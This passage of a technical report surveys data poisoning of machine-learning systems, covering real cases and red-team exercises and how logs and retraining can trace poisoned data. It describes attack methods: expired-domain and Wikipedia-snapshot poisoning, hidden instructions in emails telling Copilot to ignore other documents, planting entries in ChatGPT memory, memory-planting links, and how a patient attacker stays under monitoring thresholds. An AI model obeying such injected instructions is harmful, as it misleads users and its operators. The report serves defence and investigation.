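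Bursztein marks the Gmail attempts on a chart, so Google could evidently see them in its own data. He does not say whether the filter changed or whether more spam got through. The filter combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and some parts he kept secret, so false reports might have shifted one part without changing how the filter classified an email. Real criminals made these attempts, and Bursztein worked on the defences, but he also had some reason to focus on attacks Google had spotted rather than any it had missed.

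### Shared malware samples

Anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with many antivirus engines. Security companies share the results and use them in their own products. One bad batch of uploads can therefore reach several companies' training data at once.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to MITRE, they found that somebody had submitted many samples of it within a short time. The samples looked different on the surface, but their code was 74% to 98% similar, and a comparison of their text strings showed no difference. They also had the same compile time, the moment when a programmer turns source code into a finished program. Criminals who had each built their own version would not all have done so at the same moment.

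The researchers worked out that someone had taken one real ransomware file and run it through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code so that each copy looks new. The rewriting broke many of the copies, and by MITRE's account most would not run, but several antivirus vendors still began to classify them as ransomware.

A model trained on such files may learn to associate the ransomware family with the odd code that metame produces, and then flag harmless programs that contain similar code. MITRE states that the samples poisoned the dataset that vendors' models use. The evidence supports that claim about the dataset well, but MITRE does not describe any test of a model before and after the uploads, so readers cannot tell whether a model changed.

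The motive is unknown too. MITRE lists the actor as "unknown" and the case as an incident. The uploader may have wanted to corrupt the vendors' models, or only to see which scanners would catch the altered copies. Only the first would count as data poisoning under the usual definition. MITRE gives no references for the case, so readers cannot check McAfee's reasoning.

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues later demonstrated a more harmful use of the same route, which they call label spoofing. The attacker adds a tiny pattern that antivirus engines associate with malware to harmless software. The engines then label the software malicious, and a classifier trained on those labels learns the mistake. This falls between label flipping and clean-label poisoning, because the label is wrong but the attacker doesn't change it directly. In this demonstration, the researchers poisoned their own data.

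### Expired web domains

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later.

Meanwhile, some of the websites' owners let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy those names and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer saw one picture and later users get another. The attacker cannot change the captions but can choose which domains to buy based on them.

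The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked the prices of the expired ones. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. That is a small share, but it comes to roughly 40,000 pictures. For $1,000 he could have had between 0.01% and 0.61% of the images, depending on the dataset, according to the team's table. (The text of the paper has 0.02% to 0.79%.)

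Older datasets were generally easier to poison. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images, compared with 0.29% in the main English dataset that LAION released in 2022. The researchers also checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022, and found that an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, which gave the earliest domains time to expire.

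To find out whether people still used these lists to download images, the researchers also bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests, about 15 million a month. To exclude unrelated automated traffic, they counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to those domains. They found more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with an error message, so no user received a poisoned image.

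To test whether such an attack would work, the researchers trained an image model, which nobody else used, on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions unchanged. An attacker could have bought the domains hosting those pictures for a total of $1,000. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen photograph 60% of the time. In another test, it caused the filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

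MITRE therefore classifies the work as an exercise. To check whether anyone had already carried out such an attack, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owner since the dataset's release and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they still had the original images, they found one suspicious domain among those hosting more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was showing advertisements. Using a stricter comparison, they found two more, but the registrations had only lapsed, and the owners had saved the same images in a new format.

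LAION-400M was harder to check because images on the web often change for ordinary reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images differed from the originals. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and saw nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large, clumsy attack, but the sample could easily have missed a careful attacker with a few small domains. The researchers also no longer had the original images for an exact comparison.

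### Edits timed for a snapshot

Developers train models on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are complete copies that the site publishes for download. Vandalism on the live site usually disappears within minutes, but if a false edit is on the page when the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call planting false data this way frontrunning poisoning.

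The attacker has to know when the program will reach his page. English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several copies of the program worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady pace, and took nearly a day. Wikipedia also published the start time. Suppose the program reached an article 9 hours and 12 minutes after the start last time, and that today's snapshot began at 02:00. It should then reach the same article at about 11:12. In symbols, with t for today's times and s for those of the previous snapshot:

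> t(article) ≈ t(start) + [s(article) − s(start)]

Wikipedia does not publish the time at which it copied each article, but an attacker can estimate it by comparing the snapshot with the timestamped edit history to see which edits were included. For a rarely edited article, this leaves a gap of days, but the program copies articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap. The researchers estimated the previous copying time to within 27 minutes on average, and their forecasts for the next snapshot were mostly within about 30 minutes of these estimates. An attacker could thus expect to predict when an article will be copied to within an hour.

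An hour is often good enough. The team examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of the reverted ones had stayed up for longer than that. Acting too early gives editors time to revert the edit, while acting too late misses the snapshot. The researchers estimated the share of articles an attacker could poison as

> the average, over all articles, of E × (1 − R)

where E is 1 if the edit arrives before the copying program and 0 if it does not, and R is the chance that an editor reverts it before the program arrives. With the best timing, this came to 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

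The 6.5% figure makes more sense as the chance that a single well-timed edit to an ordinary Wikipedia article gets into the snapshot. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could really vandalise 6.5% of the site. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses, and the researchers chose the best timing in hindsight. The estimate leaves out repeated attempts, though, and an attacker who cares about one article could try again after each revert.

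Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so its schedule is easier to predict. It also makes up a larger share of the training text available in its language.

This attack would leave unusually good evidence, since Wikipedia keeps the false edit, the revert and the times of both. Carlini's team used only these public records, without making any edits, to show that the attack could work in theory.

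### What the dataset maintainers fixed

An expired domain is dangerous only if people who download an image from it cannot tell that the image has changed. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked dataset maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel does. The maintainers of six datasets did so, including LAION-400M and the three parts of its larger successor, LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the download requests they had recorded.

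The check works, but it discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although most had changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. Developers who want as many images as possible therefore have a motive to leave the check off. A hash also protects only against later changes, so an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer found it will still match.

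Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini's team suggested copying the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a while so that editors' reverts could be added. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Carlini's team reports notifying them but does not report any change to the schedule.

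### Training or live search?

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a chatbot that repeats a false claim from a web page may have found the page in a search rather than been trained on it.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake article about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini app, were repeating his claims. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly read the page through live search rather than being trained on it, since developers need far longer than a day to collect new text, train a large model on it and release the result. The demonstration is still worrying, because it shows that an attacker may be able to mislead a chatbot's users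 without poisoning its training.

The same question applies to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news. If a chatbot's answer links to a Pravda article, the chatbot probably found it through live search, and the false claim should disappear from later answers once the search tool excludes the site. Testing the chatbot with search switched off gives better evidence of what the model learned in training. Even then, the model might have learned the claim from another source, since the network copies much of its material from other outlets. To show that Pravda itself changed a model, an investigator would need the training data, or at least a false claim that appeared nowhere else.

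The date of a claim also helps show whether a chatbot looked it up or learned it in training. A chatbot that knows about an event from last week must have looked it up. A falsehood that it repeats offline must date from before its training data was collected. Counting how often chatbots repeat a network's claims is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Poison Fountain

Some people poison the web openly, as a protest. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project by people who work in AI development and want to weaken machine-learning models by distorting their training data. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to poisoned text. The campaign had then been running for about a week.

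The organisers announced their intent, which is often the hardest part of a poisoning case to prove. The campaign can affect a model only if website owners add the links, crawlers follow them, and the text passes the developer's filters and enters a training run. After one week, it could hardly have affected a model that anyone was using.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does not apply to Poison Fountain, because it concerned a rare trigger phrase, whereas Poison Fountain's text is meant to make a model worse in general. Developers can also read about the campaign and exclude its pages, at least until the organisers move them. The January reports establish that there was an attempt, but not that it made any model worse.

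### Stored models and data

Attackers could also bypass data collection and tamper with a finished model where a company stores it. A container registry is a server that stores software packages ready to run, some of which include a trained model. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private registries exposed to the internet by mistake. According to MITRE, about 70% of them let outsiders write to them as well as read them. An intruder could have replaced a package with one containing an altered model, which the company might have put into service at its next update.

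MITRE reports over 1,000 AI models in these registries, and Trend Micro reports 1,453. Neither figure separates the models in writable registries from the rest, so outsiders may have been able to alter only some of them.

The two organisations disagree about what kind of case this is. Trend Micro describes it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" against a model in the cloud. MITRE's entry lists it as an exercise, with Trend Micro's own research team as the only actor. MITRE also writes throughout of what attackers "could" do, and names no victim or altered model. This evidence suggests a real exposure but a hypothetical attack. "Data poisoning" is also a doubtful name for the case, because the NIST taxonomy classifies replacing a finished model as model poisoning.

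MITRE's labels are also an imperfect guide. In April 2020 a researcher found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to the police. The repository contained keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the system misidentify people, but does not claim that anyone did. MITRE calls this an incident, although it too was an exposure that a researcher discovered, so a reader who counted incidents without reading them would take Clearview for a victim of poisoning.

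In July 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered language model to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. They had edited an open model so that it gave one false fact. MITRE lists this as an exercise under the name PoisonGPT. The public could have downloaded the model, but MITRE does not report that it misled anyone.

Criminals who have broken into this part of the supply chain have often wanted to run hostile code on the victim's machine rather than change a model's answers. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux also got the malicious package, which sent password files, keys and other private data to the attacker. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging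 Face that connected to an attacker's computer as soon as a user loaded them. MITRE lists both as incidents. Someone could use the same access for poisoning, and would have more reason to hide it.

### Retrieval stores and memory

If an assistant reads its user's email, any stranger can add data to its retrieval store by emailing the user. In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity used this method against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. According to MITRE, Copilot added incoming emails to the collection it searched for answers. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier, worded so that Copilot would retrieve it when an employee asked where to send a payment.

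The email also contained hidden instructions for Copilot to ignore all other documents and cite the email as its source, so that the answer would look trustworthy. The attack therefore combined a false fact in a retrieval store with a prompt injection. Copilot's underlying model did not change. Microsoft replied that it was investigating. MITRE records the case as an exercise, so no company sent money to a thief because of it.

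Other researchers have used email to plant false entries in an assistant's memory, where they can outlast the conversation. In an exercise that MITRE dates to September 2025, the security company Radware sent ChatGPT users an email containing instructions for the assistant. When ChatGPT searched the mailbox, it found the email and followed the instructions, even if the user had not opened the message. Those instructions could add entries to ChatGPT's memory with orders to save sensitive information from future conversations and to fetch another of the attacker's emails later. The attacker could then change the instructions by sending a new email, without altering the memory again.

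## What does poisoning leave in operational logs?

In Radware's exercise, an investigator who had only ChatGPT's later conversations would see the odd behaviour but not the email that caused it. In other kinds of poisoning too, one log records the bad data and another records the bad output, often months later.

Log entries need much the same parts wherever they come from. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging, lists a timestamp, a source identifier for the component or person behind the entry, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity level. To connect its logs, the invented bank also needs shared identifiers, such as a payment number that appears in the data table, the prediction log and the complaints file.

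Organisations rarely publish the logs of a real poisoning, so most of the signs described here come from reasoning about how the attacks work. Nearly all of these signs also have innocent explanations.

### Data writes and access

The bank should record the time of each write to the training table, the account or program that made it, the row number, the old and new values, and the source of the data. An edit to an old row deserves a closer look than a new row, since a payment that settled three months ago rarely needs changing. A write from an employee's account also deserves a closer look if only the import program normally fills the table. The bank should also record reads, because targeted attacks work much better when the attacker knows the training data, and an unusual bulk export may come before the poisoning.

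None of this helps much when the poisoned samples arrive as ordinary customer data. For example, the thief who uses his own cards to make small payments ending in 37 cents, at one type of merchant in the early hours of the morning, might make 75 a week while the bank handles a million. If 1% of all payments end in 37 cents, 2% go to that type of merchant, 5% fall in those hours, and the three features are independent, a normal week has about 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 payments with the full pattern. The thief raises this to 85, which would almost never happen by chance. But an analyst who counts only payments ending in 37 cents sees 10,075 instead of 10,000, which is well within the usual variation.

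The analyst also doesn't know which features to combine. A table with 30 columns has 4,060 sets of three. Software can check them all, but it will find many clusters with ordinary causes, such as a chain of vending machines that has started charging 2.37 for a drink. The bank can get a list of odd clusters from the write log, but somebody then has to find out who is behind each one.

When training data comes from the web, the log should record the source address and the time of collection. *EN 304 223* (2025), a security standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets these as the minimum, so that developers can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected their datasets. It adds that developers are likely to discover poisoning after training, "if at all". In the expired-domain attack, developers need the time as well as the address to tell whether their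 data could have been altered. If a domain changed hands in June, pictures downloaded from it in May are the originals, but those downloaded in July may not be.

### Labels and feedback

A label log should show the current label, the previous label, the time, and whether an analyst, a customer's dispute or the thirty-day rule set the current label. For outside feedback, the age and history of the reporting account also help. The clearest sign of poisoning is a run of label changes in one direction from a few accounts, like the masses of false "not spam" reports that spammers sent to Gmail.

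At the bank, a dishonest analyst who marks stolen-card payments as legitimate would overturn more fraud labels than his colleagues, mostly at a few merchants. An honest analyst who specialises in those merchants might show the same pattern, so the bank should compare analysts who handle the same kind of case. It should also keep the label log where analysts cannot edit it.

Clean-label poisoning leaves no false label to find. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, so the absence of a dispute in the thief's case counts as an event. But it is very weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary payments often go undisputed too. If customers dispute 2 payments in 1,000, then 300 ordinary payments bring 0.6 disputes on average, and there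 is a 55% chance that they bring none (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55).

### Dataset versions and training runs

Each dataset version needs an identifier, a hash of its contents, a list of its rows, and counts by label and source. The entry for a training run should record the dataset version, code version, settings, starting model, test results, and who launched the run.

The bank can use these records to check that each week's new rows match that week's imports. A row missing from the import logs entered the dataset some other way. A run outside the Sunday schedule, or on a dataset version that nobody approved, also needs an explanation. The explanation will usually be routine, because engineers often rerun failed jobs.

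Test results can be an unreliable sign of availability poisoning, because the test payments may contain some of the gang's false disputes too. A better sign is the share of payments that each new version would block. If that share jumps from one Sunday to the next while customers' habits stay about the same, the labels have probably changed.

Smaller attacks are almost invisible in the figures that training software normally reports. The bank trains on about 48 million rows, so 300 planted payments make up roughly 0.0006% of them, too few to visibly move an average over all rows. An average for each merchant type and hour would be more sensitive, provided that this grouping happened to put the planted payments together.

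### Model files

Some attackers replace the finished model instead of tampering with its training data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who steals the credentials for a model registry, the store from which a live system fetches its models. The attacker then uploads a poisoned file under a movable tag such as "latest", and any system that loads models by that tag will load the poisoned file.

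The paper recommends logging every upload and tag change, and flagging any not made through the automated build system's trusted accounts. The owner should also confirm that each file came from a successful build on an authorised machine, which requires the file's hash, version, tag, uploader and build number. An attacker could instead change the settings that direct the system to its model, so the paper recommends monitoring those too. For models from a supplier, ETSI requires developers to release hashes so that customers can check they received the right file.

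Such records could have provided more information about the open container registries that Trend Micro found. A complete write log with no unexplained upload would be good evidence that no outsider had replaced a model. But a clean file record provides no evidence about the training data. If the bank's own Sunday run learns from the thief's payments, the build is authorised and the hash matches, but the model still has a backdoor.

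### Why overall accuracy misses a targeted attack

The prediction log should hold the time, the payment number, the model version, the input features, the score and the decision. The bank adds the true outcome when it becomes known. Most owners then reduce these records to one daily accuracy figure, which makes targeted poisoning hard to see.

Take a larger payment company that makes 1,000,000 decisions a day with 98% accuracy, or 20,000 errors. A poisoned model adds 200 more. Accuracy falls from 98% to 97.98%, a drop of 0.02 percentage points. Even without an attack, the daily number of errors varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

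> √(1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.02) = 140

The 200 extra errors are therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise that large on about one day in thirteen, so nobody would investigate.

Now suppose that all 200 errors fall among the 400 daily transactions of one merchant group. That group normally has about 8 errors, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.98 × 0.02) = 2.8. Its errors rise to about 208, more than 70 standard deviations above normal, and the model gets over half of the group's transactions wrong. The attack would be obvious on a chart of this group's daily errors.

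The company doesn't know which group to chart, so it has to watch many. Suppose it defines 5,000 groups by merchant, country, account age and so on, with some payments in several groups. It tests each group every day and raises an alarm when errors are more than three standard deviations above normal. For a normal distribution, the chance of crossing that line by luck is 0.135%:

> 5,000 × 0.00135 = 6.75

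That is about seven false alarms a day, or 2,500 a year. The real number would probably be higher. Small counts don't follow a normal distribution closely, and if every group had 400 transactions, the exact binomial calculation would give about 17 a day. Errors also tend to cluster, because a holiday sale or a broken card reader affects many payments at once.

If the company raised the alarm threshold to 26 errors in a group of 400, the same calculation would give less than one false alarm a year, and the attack with 208 errors would still set off the alarm immediately. But a more patient attacker could add only ten errors a day, taking the group from 8 to about 18. The higher threshold would usually miss this attack. The original one would catch it on most days, but those alarms would be mixed in with many false ones.

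The company can also count errors only after it has the right answers, which can take thirty days at the bank. Until then, it can monitor the predictions themselves. If the model suddenly approves far more payments from one group, the change appears in the log the same day. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, caution that such a shift is visible without labels but does not by itself establish that the model has become worse. The merchant may have started selling to better customers.

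### Backdoors before their first use

A backdoor can leave the prediction log unchanged for as long as the attacker withholds the trigger. If a backdoored model gives the same answer as a clean one to every input without the trigger, the two models produce identical logs until a trigger arrives, however many predictions the owner examines.

In practice, backdoors can slightly lower accuracy on normal images, as some of Khan and Abusaqer's did. An owner could hardly use so small a drop as a warning, because any retraining can cause one and the owner has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

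The first trace appears when the attacker uses the trigger, and it looks like normal activity. The log records the thief's stolen-card payments as approvals with low fraud scores. The bank learns that these were errors only weeks later, when cardholders dispute the payments. It can find what the payments have in common only if it kept the input features, because a log with only scores and decisions does not contain the 37 cents. Similarly, the trigger for a language model may be a phrase in the user's prompt, and a company that deletes prompts for privacy loses the record of it.

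ISO/IEC acknowledge in their draft that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A backdoor is an extreme case, because only the attacker knows in advance which detail will be important to log.

### Retrievals and memory writes

An assistant with a retrieval store should log the user's question, the retrieved documents with their ranks and versions, and the answer. The store should record each document's author and the time it was added. The log needs versions because someone may later correct or delete a document, and the file name alone would then no longer lead to the poisoned text.

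One sign of an attack like Zenity's on Copilot is a newly arrived outside email that ranks first for a question about payments, with an answer that cites nothing else. A new document that ranks first for many unrelated questions is also suspicious, although a company-wide holiday notice could do the same.

Naveed and colleagues explain that owners need to measure retrieval separately from the text the model generates to tell whether a bad answer came from missing material, irrelevant material or the model's poor use of good material. This separation also helps trace poisoning. If a retrieved case note already contains the wrong account number, the model probably just repeated it. If none of the retrieved documents contains it, the investigator should look at the assistant's memory or its training.

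When an assistant saves something to memory, the log should record the saved text, the time, the user, the conversation and the content that led the assistant to save it. It should also record when the assistant later uses the entry. In Radware's exercise, the memory entry would immediately look wrong if the log listed the email as its source. ETSI recommends a similar audit log for changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

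### Microsoft's search for poisoned links

The best-documented search for memory poisoning in ordinary business logs comes from Microsoft. In February 2026 its security researchers described links designed to make AI assistants favour particular companies, a practice they call AI Recommendation Poisoning.

Most major assistants let a web address contain a prompt, so clicking a link such as "Summarize with AI" opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. In this method, the button offers a summary, but the prompt also contains a hidden instruction to remember the company. Because the user's click submits the prompt, a memory log could well list the user as the source. The log would show the real origin only if it also recorded that the prompt arrived through a link.

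Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind ("over 50" elsewhere in the same post) from 31 companies. The companies, one of them a security vendor, came from 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

The prompts used similar wording. A typical one asked the assistant to summarise an article and remember the site as "a trusted source for citations". Others asked it to treat a financial blog as the go-to source on cryptocurrency in future conversations, or a health service as a source of expertise. All of them included a command meant to make the effect last. The most aggressive ones told the assistant to store whole passages of advertising copy, with product features and selling points.

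Microsoft traced the prompts to freely available tools, including the CiteMET software package. Sellers advertise such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The shared tools probably explain why companies in unrelated industries used such similar sentences, and why a keyword search worked so well.

The researchers published three searches that customers of Microsoft's security software can run on their own logs:

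- The email search looks for messages with links to assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude or Gemini, decodes the prompt in each link, and checks it for words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" or "cite".
- The chat search does the same for messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service.
- The click search applies similar rules to a log of links that users opened. It requires a feature called Safe Links.

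Each search covers one week by default and can go back 30 days, half the period Microsoft examined. The company suggests applying the same logic to web proxy logs, browser history and other records that contain web addresses. Those records would be important because a person who finds one of these buttons while browsing leaves no trace in the email or Teams logs.

A match in the email log shows that a message contained a suspicious link, a match in Teams shows that somebody posted one, and a match in the click log shows that somebody opened one. Microsoft writes that the presence of such links indicates that users "may have clicked" them. That wording is too strong even for an email match, since people ignore most links they receive.

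None of the three searches shows that an assistant saved anything or that any answer changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its post gives no number of clicks, changed memories or biased answers. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

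The keywords will also produce false positives and false negatives. A colleague's link asking ChatGPT to summarise a report on the future of farming would match because it contains the word "future". The search would miss a company's link that says "from now on, always recommend us", although Microsoft tells users to watch for those phrases.

An investigator would next check the user's list of saved memories, which Microsoft 365 Copilot and most other assistants let users inspect. An entry naming the company, saved seconds after the click, would be strong evidence that the memory changed. Showing that the entry altered a later answer requires a separate causal test.

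The finding is still important because it shows that businesses tried to plant lasting instructions in assistants' memories outside the laboratory, and left evidence that others could search for. However, Microsoft sells both the assistant at risk and the software that runs the searches, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. Later accounts can also overstate the number of companies. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has an AI-generated summary that refers to "over 50 companies". That figure appears to be the number of prompts rather than the number of companies.

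### Complaints and losses

Complaints and losses come last in the flow of data, but investigations often start with them. The bank should record the date, amount, complaint, payment number and the cause that staff assigned. The payment number connects the complaint to the model version and inputs behind the decision, so it is hard to replace, but it is easily left out.

Availability poisoning quickly brings many complaints, since people notice when a shop declines their card. A backdoor may add only a few thefts to the usual fraud losses. Sorting the losses by fraud score can help find them. A sound model misses many frauds because they are borderline, whereas a backdoor can cause a model to give a theft a very low fraud score. A cluster of losses with unusually low scores is therefore worth examining, although a skilled thief who evades the model without poisoning it could produce the same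 cluster.

The table compares the signs that the three aims of poisoning leave in operational logs. The terms only loosely fit attacks on retrieval stores and memories, since those attacks don't involve retraining the model.

| Log | Availability poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data writes | Large burst of rows from a few sources | Small cluster of rows related to the target | Small cluster sharing a rare feature or phrase |
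| Labels and feedback | Many changes in one direction | Changes around one merchant, sender or topic | Odd labels on rows with the trigger; none if the attack is clean-label |
| Datasets and training runs | Jump in the share of inputs in one class; sometimes lower test scores | Overall test scores almost unchanged | Overall test scores almost unchanged |
| Model files | No sign unless someone swapped the file | No sign unless someone swapped the file | No sign unless someone swapped the file |
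| Predictions | Errors rise in most groups | Errors rise in one group | No clear change until the attacker uses the trigger |
| Retrievals | Bad documents appear in many answers | One new document dominates one question | A document appears only when the question has a certain phrase |
| Memory writes | Many entries from outside content | An entry favouring one company or false fact | An entry that applies only under a stated condition |
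| Complaints and losses | Many, soon after release | Few, concentrated in one group | Few, and only after the first use of the trigger |

### What monitoring studies and logging standards cover

Organisations monitor some of these logs far more closely than others. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in use, 39 of them websites for commercial or open tools. Most of the monitoring covered the step where a model turns an input into an output. No source covered the whole system, from incoming data to effects on the business. This is a serious gap in monitoring for poisoning, which typically enters through the incoming data and causes losses to the business.

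There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it only offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 evaluated it in live use. The review covers monitoring in general, so even those 9 do not establish that a monitor would catch an attacker.

Among the standards, ETSI names the problem most directly. It requires operators to log system and user actions, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour "such as due to data drift or data poisoning". An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without ever checking the logs for poisoning.

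The ISO/IEC draft is more general. It lists outlier inputs, potential attacks, unwanted bias and model drift among the occasions for logging, but has no separate heading for data poisoning. It also mentions logging during model development for later audit, which could cover datasets and training runs. How much an organisation logs depends mainly on its own risk assessment, so a bank that has never considered poisoning may not keep the logs it would need.

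According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, the draft's section on what to record deals largely with errors. It calls for error codes, severity levels, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, plus context such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. This is sensible for software that breaks, but a poisoned fraud model returns a valid score on time without an error, so the context fields would be more useful than the error codes.

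The CEN draft, which is meant to support the EU's AI Act, comes closer to covering the data. Its examples of events include changes in prediction accuracy, security status, and measures of data quality and integrity. A sudden change in the share of disputed payments could fall under the last of these.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed both drafts on 5 June, when the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but lists the European version as a final draft.

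It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. VDE's summary of the international draft advises long-term storage only for logs that regulation or law requires, which protects privacy and saves money. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the European draft requires its logs to be kept longer, until people can identify the harm and its cause. It defines harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, so it is unclear whether refunds for stolen cards would qualify. If the bank deletes its write logs after ninety days, investigators of the September losses will have the bad predictions but no record of how the poisoned rows arrived in March.

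## How can an investigator trace a wrong output back to poisoned data?

Suppose in September the bank's fraud team finds 40 stolen-card payments, all for amounts ending in 37 cents, that the model scored as almost certainly legitimate. Poisoning would explain this, but so might drift, a software fault, accidental mislabelling, evasion or ordinary model error. The investigator should test the other explanations first, because traceback takes work and can end in an accusation.

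### Testing the other explanations

The investigator can start by replaying the 40 payments, feeding the features from the prediction log back into the model version that scored them. If the new scores differ from the logged ones, the problem is probably in the software around the model, or somebody has swapped the model file. Matching scores don't rule out a software fault, because the program may have logged the wrong features. The investigator can check for this by comparing the logged features with the original payment messages.

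Replaying the payments on older versions of the model helps show when the problem began. If every version up to March gives them a high fraud score and every version from April onward gives them a low one, the cause probably arrived with the April training run. If even last winter's versions give low scores, rows added in March cannot be the original cause, and evasion or an old blind spot becomes more likely.

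An investigator can use the same replay to test for drift. If customers' habits have drifted, newer versions should handle September's payments better than older ones, because they were trained on more recent data. If the newer versions do worse on one group of payments, drift is a poor explanation but still a possible one. The model could have learned to treat payments of 2.37 at vending machines as legitimate because honest customers made them, and a thief could have benefited by luck.

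To tell evasion from a backdoor, the investigator can add the suspected trigger to other payments. For example, they could add the 37-cent pattern to a hundred old frauds that both the March and April versions catch, then score them again with both versions. If the April version lets most of them through and the March version still catches them, the April version has learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a legitimate payment. If the thief had only found a gap in the model, the pattern would usually get past both versions.

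Ordinary errors often involve borderline cases, where chance in the training process can change the answer. To test for this, the bank can retrain the April version on the same rows with several random seeds. The error was probably ordinary if it appears in only some of the retrained models. If it appears in all of them, it has a more stable cause in the data or the model's design.

To check for mislabelling, analysts can relabel the suspect rows without seeing the existing labels. If they find mistakes, the bank can correct them and retrain the model. If the error then disappears, the wrong labels caused it. Analysts cannot tell from this test whether the original analyst misunderstood the rules or took a bribe. They also cannot use it to detect a clean-label attack such as the 37-cent one, in which the labels are correct.

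The investigator can then compare the last good dataset with the first bad one. At the bank, consecutive weekly datasets differ by about a million new rows, a million expired ones and some changed labels. The investigator searches these differences for rows that resemble the 40 payments and checks whether they share a source. An import fault, such as yen recorded as dollars, would affect every row from one supplier between two dates. The thief's rows would come from a few cards, perhaps all used from the same phone.

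The strongest test is to retrain without the suspect rows. The bank could train five models without the 300 suspect payments, and five more without 300 randomly chosen payments from the same type of merchant and time of night. The bank needs the second group for comparison because any change in the data or the random seed can alter a score. If the stolen-card payments get high fraud scores only when the suspect rows are missing, those rows caused the error.

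Retraining cannot show that anyone intended the error. A night-shift worker who bought the same 2.37 coffee 300 times could have had the same effect on the model. An investigator needs other evidence of intent, such as the same phone being used for both the small payments in March and the thefts in September.

### Worse behaviour without an attacker: GPT-4o

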